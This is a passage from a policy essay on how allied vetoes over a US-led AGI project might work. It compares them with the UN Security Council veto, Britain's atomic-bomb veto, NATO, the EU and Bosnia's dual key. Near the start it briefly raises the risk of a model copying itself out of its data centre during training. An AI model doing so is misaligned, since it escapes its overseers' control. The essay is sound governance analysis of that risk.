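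The list does not mention starting a training run, although members would need a two-thirds vote to agree on a general safety policy for development. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that catastrophe could come during training or internal use, before any release. For example, a model might copy itself out of the data centre, or its own developers might misuse it. If "deployment" is read narrowly, this could happen before the allies had a chance to vote.

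A director could also split a large decision into several small ones. If the director expected the allies to reject a new military system, he or she could approve its parts as separate research contracts, each too small to need a vote. The system would already exist by the time anybody proposed to deploy it, and the allies would be under pressure to let the project use it.

Somebody therefore has to decide which category a proposal belongs to. If the board decides by simple majority, the United States controls the outcome, and the veto covers only what Washington agrees to submit. If any ally can declare a decision major, the allies can extend the veto to everything. Intelsat's permanent rules left such disputes to the chair of its board, whose ruling stood unless two thirds overturned it. An AGI project could appoint a chair or a small panel from several countries and require a ruling within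 a day. The members would then fight over the appointment, because the power to classify decisions would be valuable.

Scher and colleagues chose limits on computation partly because treaties with numerical limits avoid disputes about what words mean. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training it. However, a fixed limit on computation goes out of date. By their account, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 10²³, and a rule that required allied consent only at or above 10²⁴ would not cover the new model. The members would have to keep lowering the limit, and if each reduction needed every ally's consent, any ally that wanted fewer restrictions could block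 it.

An emergency exception raises a similar difficulty, because a director who can act without consent in an emergency has a reason to declare one. The rules could allow him only to stop or restrict activities, which would make a false emergency much less useful to someone seeking power. But that limit would also prevent him from quickly deploying a defensive model against an attack. If the rules let him deploy one for a few days, subject to review, they would have to prohibit certain actions in that time, such as releasing the weights or changing whom the model obeys. The allies would then rely on those few prohibitions and on some means of enforcing them during the emergency.

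## Whether a veto restrains the strongest state: the Security Council and the atomic bomb

A foreign veto protects people only if the American government respects it even when that government badly wants to act. The United States formally accepted foreign vetoes in the UN Charter, which lets four other countries block the Security Council from authorising force, and in a wartime agreement that let Britain block the use of the atomic bomb. It used force without the Council's authorisation in 1999 and 2003, and negotiated an end to Britain's veto in 1948.

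### The Security Council's rule

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that serve for two years. A decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member can abstain or stay away without blocking a decision. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council when North Korea invaded the South, so the other members could call for military help without a Soviet veto.

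A permanent member's vote against a draft resolution counts as a veto only if the draft otherwise has the required support (UK government, *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council*, 2015). On 30 October 2026, for example, the United States voted against a Russian draft on Western Sahara, but this was not a veto because only three members voted for the draft (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026).

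When the great powers founded the UN in 1945, they insisted on a veto for themselves alone. Any member of the League of Nations' council had been able to block action, and the founders blamed this for the League's paralysis. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes how an American senator, Tom Connally, told smaller states that they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy. The great powers could demand a veto because the organisation would have failed without them. In an AGI project, the weaker members would be asking for a veto, and the United States could carry on if they left.

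No permanent member can lose its veto against its will, because an amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five. If allies obtained a veto over changes to an AGI project's treaty, that veto would, on paper, be just as hard to take away.

### Who uses the veto

SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026, which blocked 265 proposals. The table's last column adds the vetoes news organisations reported in September and October.

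| Permanent member | Vetoes to 7 April 2026 | Of which since 1990 | With those of September and October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 42 | 158 |
| United States | 94 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 22 | 19 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Permanent members vetoed 21 draft resolutions between January 2022 and October 2026, according to the UN's list (Dag Hammarskjöld Library, *Security Council*) and later news reports. Russia vetoed fourteen of them, five together with China. In 2022 it blocked one draft that deplored its invasion of Ukraine and another that condemned the referendums it had organised on Ukrainian territory. It also blocked drafts on aid to Syria, sanctions on Mali and the war in Sudan. The United States vetoed the other seven, all on Israel and the Palestinians, including calls for a ceasefire in Gaza and Palestine's application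 to join the UN.

Most of these vetoes protected the country that used them or one of its partners. The longer record is similar. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) lists 58 draft resolutions blocked by vetoes between 2000 and September 2025. In about two thirds of these cases, Russia vetoed a draft on Syria or Ukraine, or the United States vetoed a draft on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

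The main reason to be careful with the comparison is that an ally's veto over an AGI project would work against the strongest member, whereas the Council's veto usually works for a powerful one. The UN record shows that powerful states readily use a veto to escape outside control, which supports the suspicion that Washington would want one for itself. It is much weaker evidence of whether Canada or the Netherlands would dare to use a veto against Washington. Britain and France, the permanent members most like those allies, last vetoed anything in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of its invasion of Panama.

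Three vetoes in 2026 did go against American wishes. In April, Russia and China blocked a draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, and in September they blocked another that would have renewed a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran. In October, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara. Each draft had eleven votes in favour.

After the veto on the Iran panel, the American ambassador said that Washington would form its own panel and invite other countries to join, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. Russia had ended a similar panel on North Korea in March 2024, and less than seven months later the United States and ten other countries announced their own monitoring team. The vetoes deprived the monitors of UN authority but could not stop willing governments from watching ships and publishing reports.

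The vote on Western Sahara had a more lasting effect because the mandate of the UN mission there would expire on 31 October unless the Council renewed it. The American draft would have kept a mission in place until at least the following April, and the rival Russian draft would have extended it for a year. Both failed, so the mission ended, although neither country had proposed ending it. Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026) reports that the European Union's ambassador complained of a hasty withdrawal with no proper transition. If an AGI project's permission to run a safety team had to be renewed every year, the members could lose the team in the same way even if they all wanted one.

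### Delay, and drafts that never reach a vote

In *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, Martin Binder and Jonathan Golub (2020) studied how long civil conflicts took to reach the Council's agenda. Some reached it within days, others took years or decades, and some never reached it. The permanent members' interests affected the timing, but so did civilian deaths, effects on neighbouring countries, the elected members' interests, and how far members' preferences differed.

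No permanent member can veto putting a subject on the agenda, because that is a procedural matter. Some of the UN's slowness therefore comes from disagreement and inattention, and would remain without the veto. The finding about severe conflicts is mildly encouraging for an AGI project, since it suggests that governments pay attention sooner when harm is visible. However, putting a subject on the agenda only starts the discussion, and a project dealing with stolen model weights would need a decision.

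The formal count also leaves out proposals that governments abandon or weaken because they expect a veto. Diplomats call this the pocket veto. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases where the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action against atrocities. It also explains that nobody has a reliable count because a draft usually leaves a written record only if its sponsors circulate it formally, and they seldom do so unless they expect it to pass. A threat may be only a hint in a private conversation, which the government concerned can later deny.

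The draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz shows the combined effect of a veto threat and a veto. Gulf states had wanted permission to use force to protect shipping. The sponsors removed that permission from the text, but Russia and China still vetoed the draft, according to AFP's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

A veto holder gains more power when permission is about to expire. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a draft that would have kept an aid route into Syria open for up to a year. The authorisation lapsed two days later. The gap lasted only two days because the other Council members gave way and accepted the six months that Russia had offered.

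Vetoes can also stall appointments. In an informal poll on 30 November 2026, Rebeca Grynspan, the front-runner to be the next UN secretary-general, again drew two votes against her from permanent members, as The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026) reports. The outgoing secretary-general's term was due to end a month later. An AGI project that needed every ally's consent to appoint a director would need a rule for who takes charge until they agree.

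### Kosovo and Iraq

In 1998 the Council demanded that Yugoslavia stop its violence against the Albanian population of Kosovo, but it did not authorise force. NATO governments expected Russia, and perhaps China, to veto any authorisation, so they did not ask for a vote. NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999. Two days later Russia and its supporters proposed a resolution demanding an end to the attacks, but the Council rejected it by twelve votes to three.

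The bombing lasted 78 days. The Council then adopted Resolution 1244, which authorized a peacekeeping force and a civilian administration in Kosovo. Russia voted for it and China abstained. The two countries had been unable to prevent the war, but NATO governments still wanted their agreement to the settlement.

Four years later the United States did seek authorisation, or something close to it. In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The United States, Britain and Spain then proposed a second resolution that would have cleared the way for an invasion. On 10 March 2003 President Jacques Chirac said that France would vote against it whatever the circumstances. The sponsors also lacked the nine votes they needed, and on 17 March they withdrew the draft. The invasion began three days later.

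Washington and London argued that the Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iraq already permitted force, so they did not need a new one. Most international lawyers rejected this reading, but no body had the power to overrule the two governments. Under an AGI treaty, a US administration could similarly argue that the allies had already approved a disputed deployment as part of an earlier programme.

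Acting without the Security Council's consent did cost the United States money. Foreign governments paid most of the roughly $60 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council authorised, but American taxpayers paid most of the much larger cost of the 2003 Iraq War. The two wars also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra cost came from the lack of authorisation.

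Turkey's refusal had a more direct effect. On 1 March 2003 its parliament declined to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, and the army had to drop its plan for a northern front. Turkey had no vote on the Council at the time, while France had a veto, but the army's plan relied on Turkish land and on nothing that France controlled.

Neither war closely resembles an AGI project. The United States already commanded the forces it used, and the UN had no way to stop them. But under MacAskill's plan, the allies would hold some of the computing power and parts of the encrypted weights.

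### Bargaining with a state that can act alone

*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models what happens when one member can act without the Council. It covers the years after the Cold War, when the United States could often use force alone or with a few allies. In the model, a credible threat to do so changes what the other members will accept, because blocking a proposal no longer preserves the status quo.

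In the earlier example on a line, the United States wanted to add 8 gigawatts of capacity, and the ally that preferred 3 would accept no more than 6. Now suppose the United States can leave the project and add all 8 alone. It would lose money and goodwill by leaving, and it considers that loss as bad as missing its target by 1 gigawatt.

The ally now compares each proposal with 8 and will accept anything lower. The United States will accept 7 or more, since acting alone is as bad for it as getting 7. The result is 8 if the United States makes the proposal and 7 if the ally does. Even the ally at -1, which used to block every increase, would vote for 7 to keep the United States from adding 8.

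An ally can therefore gain no more from its veto than the United States would lose by bypassing it. If that loss rose to five gigawatts, an ally that made the proposal could hold the increase to three. If it exceeded eight, the United States would prefer no change to acting alone, so its threat to do so would not be credible and the veto would regain its full force.

If allies approved every American proposal, that would therefore not necessarily show that they agreed with Washington, since they might just expect it to go ahead regardless. The model also implies that allies would lose influence once AGI made the United States less dependent on what they supply.

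In this example, two sides with full information always reach a deal, but Security Council members reached none over Kosovo or Iraq. A veto holder may think the threat is a bluff. It may also prefer defeat to endorsing a policy its voters hate, which fits Ganghof's criticism that players do not accept every small improvement.

The strong state can also buy votes. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent on average while the country held an elected seat. Elected members have no veto, so they resemble allies whose votes count towards a two-thirds majority.

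### Attempts to get round the veto

In November 1950, after the Soviet Union returned to the Council and began blocking action on Korea, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. It lets the Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, take up a threat to peace when the permanent members disagree. The Council can refer a matter to the Assembly with any nine votes, because the referral is procedural and the veto doesn't apply. If the Assembly is not sitting, it can meet within 24 hours.

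The Uniting for Peace procedure lets the General Assembly act quickly, but the Assembly can only recommend action. According to Security Council Report, it has used the procedure once to recommend force, in Korea in 1951, and lawyers still disagree about whether it was endorsing what the Council had already decided.

The Suez crisis of 1956 is the best evidence that the procedure can matter. Britain and France vetoed calls for an end to the attack on Egypt, so the Council referred the matter to the Assembly, which demanded a ceasefire. Both countries withdrew by the end of the year. The votes isolated them, but American financial pressure probably did more, because Britain needed help to defend the pound and the United States withheld it. No country had comparable power over the United States in 2003.

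Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to debate every veto within ten working days, unless it is already discussing the matter in an emergency session. The country that used the veto may speak first. The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* explains that the debate cannot overturn the veto. The rule is meant to make vetoes politically damaging for the countries that use them, but members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, though there might have been more without the debates. Every permanent member that has used a veto since the rule began has chosen to defend it in the Assembly, so the rule has at least led to public explanations. An AGI project could similarly require an ally that blocked a safety measure to explain why, although secrecy might keep the explanation from the public.

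The Charter requires a country that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but the members have let this rule lapse. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and a scholar's count of sixteen violations between 1952 and 1990. The permanent members have little reason to enforce the rule against one another, since each might be the next to break it. A rule that barred the United States from voting on its own misconduct would be at similar risk of lapsing if the allies feared losing their votes too.

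Another method is to change what happens when the Council fails to agree. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint from one participant would bring UN sanctions back after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would help to restore the sanctions rather than block them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025. But Russia and China deny that the sanctions are in force, and in September 2026 they vetoed the panel that was to monitor them. The clause had its intended legal effect, but it could not make unwilling governments enforce the sanctions.

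### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

The closest precedent for a foreign veto over an AGI project is the Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed on 19 August 1943. British scientists had made important early progress towards an atomic bomb, but the American programme had overtaken theirs, and Churchill wanted to regain access to information that American officials had been withholding since the start of that year.

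The two leaders promised never to use the bomb against each other and not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent". Neither would give information to another country unless both agreed. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. The agreement also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian.

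In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a further note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. It said that the bomb might, "after mature consideration", be used against Japan, and that full collaboration should continue after the war until both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy of the note.

According to the committee's minutes, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told members on 4 July 1945 that Britain agreed to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. The first test took place twelve days later, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

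The veto thus caused no delay, but the case doesn't show whether it could have restrained the United States, because Churchill wanted to use the bomb. He later wrote that the decision had never been an issue. Britain set no conditions on targets, warnings or the number of bombs, so the United States needed no further approval to bomb Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima. Allies could avoid delay in an AGI emergency by consenting in advance, but consent this broad would leave the important choices to Washington.

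The agreement was also secret, and Congress did not know about it when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which prohibited most sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain. When leading members of Congress learned about the British veto in May 1947, they were appalled that a foreign government could forbid the United States to use its main weapon. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper pressed to have the veto removed, and Vandenberg warned officials that it could endanger the Marshall Plan, the programme of American aid on which Britain's recovery depended.

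Britain could still trade its half of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, because the American weapons programme was short of ore. On 7 January 1948 the committee approved a new understanding that cancelled the Quebec Agreement, gave the United States all the Congo's ore for two years, and gave Britain technical information in nine areas. The original terms required Britain's consent to end its veto. Britain gave that consent, but it was in a poor position to refuse.

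The change soon mattered in the Korean War. On 30 November 1950, President Harry Truman told reporters that use of the bomb was under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to seek a promise that Truman would consult Britain. In the published statement, Truman said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed.

Britain later recovered some influence through its territory. In January 1952 the British and American governments confirmed that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be decided jointly. From the late 1950s, Britain also hosted American Thor missiles that could launch a nuclear attack only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. Neither arrangement covered American weapons elsewhere. This suggests that allies might gain real power over AGI data centres on their soil, while the United States would remain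 free to use its own.

An AGI veto could be more durable than Britain's veto over the atomic bomb, because Congress could ratify a public treaty and eight allies together would have more to withhold than Britain did. Still, the British case is a reason for doubt. Britain was a close wartime ally with a signed promise, and its veto lasted less than four and a half years.

### The Baruch Plan

While Britain's secret veto was still in force, the United States publicly proposed a different treatment of vetoes. On 14 June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission under which an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activity, beginning with uranium mining. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

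Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. He argued for speed as well as justice, telling the commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and that delay might mean death. He did not propose changing the veto in any other field.

The Soviet Union objected that it would have to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. It also expected to lose most votes, since the UN then had a large pro-Western majority. Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko proposed to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and to leave the veto untouched. The commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council.

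The plan never took effect, so it provides no evidence about how well punishment without a veto would work. It does show how hard it is to get a state that expects to be outvoted to accept such a rule. The United States was giving up a veto it had little reason to think it would need. In an AGI project, the United States might be the one refusing to let a majority of allies punish it.

Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, argued that punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule, so the clause only gave Moscow a reason to reject the treaty. The same objection applies to any AGI treaty that lets allies vote to penalise the United States but gives them nothing to withhold from it.

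## How long consensus delays decisions: NATO and the European Union

For decades, NATO and the European Union (EU) have let single members block some decisions, so their histories give an idea of how much delay such rules cause. Under the same rules, each organisation has sometimes acted within days of an emergency and sometimes spent more than a year on a single step.

### How the two organisations decide

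NATO, the military alliance of 32 countries, never votes. According to NATO, its members consult until they reach a decision that all can accept, both in the North Atlantic Council, its main decision-making body, and in every committee. The founding treaty requires unanimity only for inviting new members. Otherwise the consensus rule is a custom that the treaty does not mention, as Loren Traugutt points out in a report for the NATO Defense College (2016).

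Many decisions pass by a silence procedure. The secretary general or a committee's chair sends the members a draft with a deadline, and the draft becomes a decision if nobody objects in time. *To Protect the Pledge* argues that this lets governments save face, because they can accept something they dislike without voting for it. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* gives the example of Greece, which was uneasy about going to war over Kosovo in 1999 but did not object because it knew its allies wanted to act.

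Under this procedure, a government that is undecided or has not read the draft does not delay the others. An AGI project could save time in the same way, but an ally that did not understand a technical proposal would then approve it by default.

EU governments must be unanimous on foreign policy (including sanctions), taxation, the admission of new members and the long-term budget. For most other laws they need only a qualified majority, which is 55 per cent of the member states (15 of the present 27) representing 65 per cent of the population. An abstention does not prevent unanimity. In foreign policy, a government can also abstain formally and be excused from applying the decision.

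Tsebelis measured how restrictive the EU's majority rules were by counting the combinations of countries that could pass a law. When the EU had 15 members, 2,549 of the 32,768 possible combinations had enough votes (7.8 per cent). With 25 members and the rules agreed at Nice in 2001, the share fell to 3.6 per cent. A convention proposed a simpler rule in 2003 that would have raised the share to 22.5 per cent, and the compromise of 2004, which is essentially today's rule, gave about 10 per cent. Under unanimity, only the combination of all members can pass a law, which for 25 members is one in about 33.5 million.

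Like the Banzhaf index, the count does not include what governments want, as Tsebelis acknowledges. It therefore describes how demanding a rule is but does not predict how long a decision will take.

The reform itself took more than a decade. Poland and Spain vetoed the convention's proposal in December 2003 because it would have given them less voting weight than the Nice rules did. Those rules stayed in force during the deadlock, so neither country lost anything by waiting. The new majority rule took effect in November 2014.

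### Ten decisions compared

The table lists five decisions involving NATO and five by the EU. In the Srebrenica case, the objectors were UN officers, because an air attack in Bosnia needed the UN's approval as well as NATO's.

| Decision | Sought | Taken | Who objected and what they obtained | How the block ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO: authority for air strikes around Sarajevo | 6 February 1994 | 9 February 1994 | No ally blocked it | No block |
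| UN and NATO: air support at Srebrenica | 6 July 1995 | 11 July 1995 | UN officers; nothing | The UN approved as the town was falling |
| NATO: invoking mutual defence for the US | 11 September 2001 | 12 September 2001, provisionally | No ally blocked it | No block |
| NATO: planning the defence of Turkey | Mid-January 2003 | 16 February 2003 | France, Germany and Belgium; a statement limiting the decision to Turkey's defence | NATO used a committee without France |
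| NATO: admitting Sweden | 18 May 2022 | 7 March 2024 | Turkey and Hungary; changes to Swedish law and policy, and arms deals | Both parliaments ratified |
| EU: freezing the Russian central bank's assets | 24 February 2022 | 28 February 2022 | No government blocked it | No block |
| EU: embargo on Russian oil | 4 May 2022 | 3 June 2022 | Hungary; an exemption for pipeline oil | Compromise |
| EU: €50 billion for Ukraine | 14 December 2023 | 1 February 2024 | Hungary; a yearly debate on the aid | Pressure from the other 26 |
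| EU: first group of membership talks with Ukraine | About January 2025 | 15 June 2026 | Hungary; recognition of its concerns about minority rights | New Hungarian government and a compromise |
| EU: remaining groups of talks | July 2026 | Hungary expected to lift its last objections on 20 November 2026 | Hungary; changes to Ukraine's minority-language rules | Concessions in stages |

The three decisions that nobody blocked took between one and four days. The others took between five days and almost 22 months. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so an average would mean little, but they show that decisions can be quick under a consensus rule and that the delay comes when a member uses the rule to block one.

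### Quick and slow consensus in NATO

On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, NATO's council invoked Article 5 of its treaty, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. The decision was conditional on the attack having come from abroad. The allies confirmed it on 2 October, after American officials had presented their evidence. On 4 October, more than three weeks after the attacks, they agreed to eight practical measures that the United States had requested.

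Nobody doubted that an attack had happened, and agreeing committed each ally to fairly little, because Article 5 lets each ally choose what action it considers necessary. An ally on the board of an AGI project might agree just as quickly that thieves had stolen a model's weights, but agreeing to shut down its own data centres in response would require it to give up much more.

In January 2003 the United States asked NATO to plan the defence of Turkey in case Iraq attacked it during an American invasion. UN inspectors were still at work in Iraq, and France, Germany and Belgium thought the planning would suggest that war was inevitable. The secretary general set a deadline of 10 February, after which the request would be approved if no member had objected. The three countries objected before it expired. On the same day Turkey asked for formal consultations about the threat to its security.

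NATO then moved the question to its Defence Planning Committee, to which France did not belong because it had left the alliance's integrated military command in 1966. Germany and Belgium gave way there on 16 February. The dispute had lasted a month, but the invasion did not begin until 20 March, so the delay did not leave Turkey undefended during the war. NATO could avoid a French veto this way only because France was outside the command. France later rejoined, and NATO abolished the committee in 2010.

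Sweden took much longer to join. It applied together with Finland on 18 May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and every ally had to ratify the treaty admitting it. By the end of September, 28 of the 30 allies had done so. The last two, Turkey and Hungary, took about 17 more months.

Turkey accused Sweden of sheltering Kurdish militants. While Turkey delayed ratifying Sweden's NATO membership, Sweden tightened its terrorism law and lifted restrictions on arms exports to Turkey. After the Turkish parliament ratified in January 2024, the American government approved a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey. Hungary's parliament ratified in February, three days after Hungary agreed to buy four Swedish fighters. Turkey was partly a holdout, because some of its gains concerned Sweden's policies but the F-16s came from a third country.

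The wait was tolerable because Britain and others had promised to help Sweden if it was attacked in the meantime. This fits Alesina and Drazen's model, in which a dispute lasts longer when delay hurts the parties less. For the same reason, Sweden's 22-month wait is a poor guide to how long allies would argue during an attack.

### Authority given in advance

Governments can avoid having to meet during an emergency by agreeing beforehand on what an official may do. On 30 January 1999 NATO's council authorised the secretary general, Javier Solana, to order air strikes on Yugoslavia. He gave the order on 23 March, after consulting the allies, and the bombing began the next day.

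After agreeing to a bombing campaign, the allies still had to decide what to bomb. The council approved broad categories of target, and American, British and French leaders reviewed many of the sensitive targets individually. France, for example, objected to attacks on bridges in Belgrade. Allies could also refuse missions for their own aircraft or for aircraft flying from their bases. American commanders complained that these reviews and refusals slowed the campaign, and the United States kept some missions by its stealth aircraft outside NATO's planning system. Allies that approve an AGI deployment in principle might likewise want a say over each use of the model, and Washington might respond by keeping some uses to itself.

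Authority given in advance works best when officials can recognise the emergency and have a limited set of responses. NATO commanders launch fighters to intercept an unidentified aircraft without calling a meeting, because governments have already agreed on the rules. Governments have also agreed in advance on rules for defence against ballistic missiles, which may arrive within minutes. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine, the allies activated defence plans prepared earlier, giving NATO's top commander more freedom to move troops.

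Such rules work only if somebody foresees the emergency. An AGI project could write a plan for the theft of its weights, but it would struggle to write one for a kind of behaviour that no model had yet shown.

### Two keys in Bosnia

During the war in Bosnia, the UN had peacekeepers on the ground and NATO had aircraft. An air attack needed the approval of both, an arrangement officials called the dual key. The UN's *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999) describes this arrangement in detail as part of an inquiry into the fall of the town of Srebrenica.

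NATO reached consensus quickly. A mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market on 5 February 1994, the UN secretary-general asked NATO the next day to authorise air strikes, and its council had agreed by 9 February. Using air power proved harder, because the UN and NATO both had to approve an attack and each sometimes withheld approval. When the peacekeepers first asked for air support, near Bihać on 12 March, approval took so long that no attack followed. In April, NATO aircraft bombed Serb forces attacking Goražde, but after those forces shot down a NATO plane, NATO's southern commander refused to approve further strikes on individual tanks and guns.

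A lightly armed Dutch battalion was stationed in Srebrenica, one of six "safe areas" the UN had a mandate to protect. Bosnian Serb forces attacked on 6 July 1995. The battalion asked for air support several times over the next three days, and UN officers in Sarajevo refused. The UN's senior officials for the region met in Geneva on 8 July but didn't discuss the attack, because nobody had told them how serious it was. A request reached the UN headquarters in Zagreb on the evening of 10 July. Aircraft could have been ready within an hour, but the UN's force commander decided against using them because it was dark and he thought Dutch infantry were better able to stop the Serb soldiers.

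The next morning the battalion took shelter, expecting a large air attack at about 06:50, while its superiors waited for it to report a new advance and ask for help. The battalion appears to have sent a request at 07:45 and another later. About half an hour may have been lost because the fax line was down, the form was the wrong one, or an officer thought it was incomplete. The request reached Sarajevo at around 10:00 and Zagreb an hour later. Yasushi Akashi, the secretary-general's special representative, approved it at 12:17.

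By then NATO's aircraft, which had taken off early that morning, needed to return to Italy to refuel. Two planes dropped their bombs at about 14:40, half an hour after Serb soldiers had raised their flag in the town. In the following days Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys. In November 1999, 7,336 people from Srebrenica were still unaccounted for.

Former officials at a conference on the massacre's history agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). The UN's chronology suggests that much of the delay came from the UN's own chain of command. About four and a half of the almost seven hours between the first request on 11 July and the bombs passed inside the UN, where a request went through Tuzla, Sarajevo and the force commander in Zagreb before it reached Akashi. The inquiry records several refusals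 by UN officers that week and none by NATO. An ally's veto over an AGI project could be similarly slow if a question had to pass from a technical adviser to a ministry, then to the cabinet and the head of government.

The UN's leaders were also deeply reluctant to use air power. They feared that the UN would seem to have entered the war, that they would lose control of events, that aid deliveries would stop and that Serb forces would take revenge on peacekeepers. The last fear was realistic, because Serb forces had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage in May and June. After NATO bombed them on 11 July, they threatened to kill their Dutch captives. The Dutch defence minister asked Akashi to stop the attack, and he did. The Netherlands held neither key, but it had a veto in practice because its soldiers were in danger.

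Governments then changed the arrangement but kept both keys. Ministers met in London on 21 July, and on 25 July NATO's council authorised sustained air strikes to defend Goražde. On 1 August it extended the authorisation to the other remaining safe areas. According to the United Nations, the secretary-general moved the UN's key from Akashi to the force commander, although Akashi had worried that the new rules made strikes almost automatic.

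Shortly after 11:00 on 28 August, another mortar round killed 37 people in and around the same Sarajevo market. The force commander was away, so the UN commander in Sarajevo held the key. He first got a group of peacekeepers out of Serb territory, where they could have become hostages. At about 20:00 he turned the key without consulting his superiors or the countries that had supplied the troops. NATO's southern commander agreed, and the bombing began at 03:00 on 30 August.

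The two commanders had also agreed that the strikes would continue until they jointly judged that the threat to Sarajevo was over. Either organisation had previously been able to prevent an attack by withholding consent, but under this agreement neither could easily end the campaign alone. Akashi told the Bosnian Serb leader that UN officials were not in a position to stop it.

UN headquarters learned of the decision six hours after the commander made it, and noted with concern that it had not yet received confirmation of who had fired the mortar. A later review found the evidence against the Serb side clear, but the commander could have acted just as freely if he had been wrong. An AGI project could place allied officers beside the American director and give them similar keys. This would save hours, but each ally would have to trust one officer with a decision that its leaders might want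 to make themselves.

### Hungary and aid to Ukraine

Most of the EU's recent disputes over unanimity involve Hungary. Viktor Orbán, its prime minister until 2026, quickly let through the first sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine, including the freeze on the Russian central bank's assets, but he resisted when a measure threatened Hungary's economy. On 4 May 2022, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, announced a plan for an embargo on Russian oil. Hungary relied on Russian oil delivered by pipeline and held out for a month until the other members exempted it.

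At an EU summit on 14 December 2023, every leader except Hungary's Viktor Orbán wanted to open membership talks with Ukraine and give it €50 billion over four years. Orbán left the room while the other 26 agreed to the talks, then vetoed the money. The day before, the Commission had released about €10 billion that it had withheld from Hungary over the independence of its courts. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions, but critics suspected it was paying for Orbán's consent. His veto delayed the wartime aid by seven weeks. He accepted it on 1 February 2024, after the other leaders had prepared to raise the money without Hungary, and got little more than a promise of a yearly debate in return.

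Even after EU membership talks open in principle, every member must agree to open each of the six groups of subjects, called clusters, to be negotiated. Hungary blocked Ukraine's first cluster for 17 months. The EU opened it on 15 June 2026, after Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in the April election. *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?* (Jarábik, 2026) describes the opening as a compromise in which Hungary secured recognition of its long-standing concerns about the Hungarian minority in Ukraine.

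Hungary kept using its veto after Magyar's government replaced Orbán's. Pitsuriak (2026), citing *Politico*, reports that in June Hungary alone opposed a joint letter that the EU needed before it could open more clusters. The new government also had the words "as soon as possible" removed from a passage on Ukrainian membership. It argued that opening all six clusters at once would be unfair to the Balkan countries that had been waiting for years. In July the EU opened a second cluster, on external relations, but Hungary blocked two others.

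In September Hungary demanded that Ukraine carry out the promises it had made over the summer to guarantee the Hungarian minority's rights in education, culture and language, according to *Ungaria pune din nou frână Ucrainei în drumul spre UE*. The Hungarian foreign minister said that Ukraine was already working on the changes, Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026) reports. Ukraine changed its rules on minority languages, and in October Hungary unblocked two of the four remaining clusters but refused to unblock the other two, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine’s last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*. On 20 November diplomats told Euronews (2026) that Hungary would drop its objections to the last two that day. The EU had hoped to open all six clusters in July.

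The change of government therefore mattered, but less than it might have seemed in April. Orbán had refused any progress, while Magyar allowed it in stages and made a specific demand at each one. Researchers who predict a veto's effects from one leader's views may miss interests that the next leader shares. This would matter for an AGI project meant to last decades.

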